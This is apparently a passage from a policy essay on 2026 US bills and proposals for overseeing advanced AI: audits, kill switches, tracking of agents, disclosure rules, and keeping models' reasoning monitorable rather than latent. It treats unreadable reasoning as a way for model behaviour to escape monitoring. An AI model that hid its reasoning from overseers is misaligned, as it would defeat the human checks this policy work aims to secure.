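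The bills that members of Congress had introduced or announced by mid-September took other approaches. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several:

- The FRONTIER Act would require audits and allow the commerce secretary to suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".
- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep a way to shut their systems down.
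- The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask a federal standards body for ways to track agents and monitor their actions.
- A bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban "superintelligence" permanently.

The Sanders bill would also pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. Those rules could presumably cover whether models' reasoning must be readable. The Stop Rogue AI Act instead addresses agents' actions, but unreadable reasoning matters most when actions reveal little.

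Other proposals would require disclosure. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports on a Senate measure that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to tell the federal government how much they use AI to develop new models. Neither proposal is a rule about reasoning, but lawmakers could extend either one to include the indicators that Davies and Bearman want. Disclosure alone may not be enough. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI reported Astra's decline, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

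People outside government made blunter demands. *What is neuralese?*, a post written the day after the report about Astra's design, argues that companies will move entirely to latent reasoning unless regulations "with teeth" or a revolt by their own employees stops them.

On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress to impose common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and pre-deployment evaluations on the company and its competitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The common tests could cover monitorability.

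A draft federal provision could rule out state laws on legibility. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft, from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, would override state laws on how developers build models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and states could still regulate how people use AI. Because it would cover what a developer does before deployment, it would probably stop a state from banning a training method or capping depth. A minimum score might survive if the state framed it as a condition of use. According to the office of one sponsor, Lori Trahan, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

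Congress had not settled any of this by the start of December. Jay Obernolte, the other lead sponsor, had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of the Democrats' AI policy is still unclear and that states may move faster. Van Hollen ran for leader of the Senate Democrats and lost on 1 December.

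### Audits, and developers beyond a rule's reach

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thinks the main danger is too much state regulation. His *Be It Enacted*, published in Hyperdimensional, proposes a federal law to override state rules on AI. He has also argued for independent technical audits, which would work better for legibility than for most safety questions. An auditor could look at what the graders received, or calculate a model's depth, and publish a conclusion without revealing trade secrets. Auditors can also change their tests between models, whereas a legislature that wrote a number into law in 2025 would have had to amend it after Astra.

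Audits also have limits, because somebody has to decide what counts as a pass and companies can control what the public hears. Hindustan Times reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a pilot review. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed urged the company in an open letter not to use their case as a pretext for ending its work with outside auditors. Audits wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill if the law required them and protected the auditors' right to publish.

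An American audit would not reach a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights and has no office in the United States, but a government could enforce some rules without one. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can work out its depth from the published design. They can also run it and read its raw reasoning, as OpenAI did when it compared the monitorability of its models with that of models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. A government could apply a depth cap or a minimum monitorability score to foreign open models through the cloud companies that host them and through its own purchases. It couldn't enforce a ban on outcome training this way, because the weights don't record how a laboratory trained the model.

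Private users could still download any open model, and the best of these are only months behind the leading models. In August, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, five Democratic senators complained that the Trump administration's unpredictable restrictions were driving customers towards Chinese open models. The administration had just forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The senators called for a clear and predictable law. Customers can plan for a modest cap on depth more easily than for a sudden loss of access.

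A strict American rule would be much harder to sustain alone, because if it held American models back enough, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones whose models could loop freely. The two governments would need to reach an agreement before the disadvantage grew that large. They could begin with open-weight models, because each side could run the other's models on its own computers to check compliance. For closed models, each would have to let the other's inspectors, or a trusted third party, examine designs that companies are reluctant to show even to evaluators in their own country.
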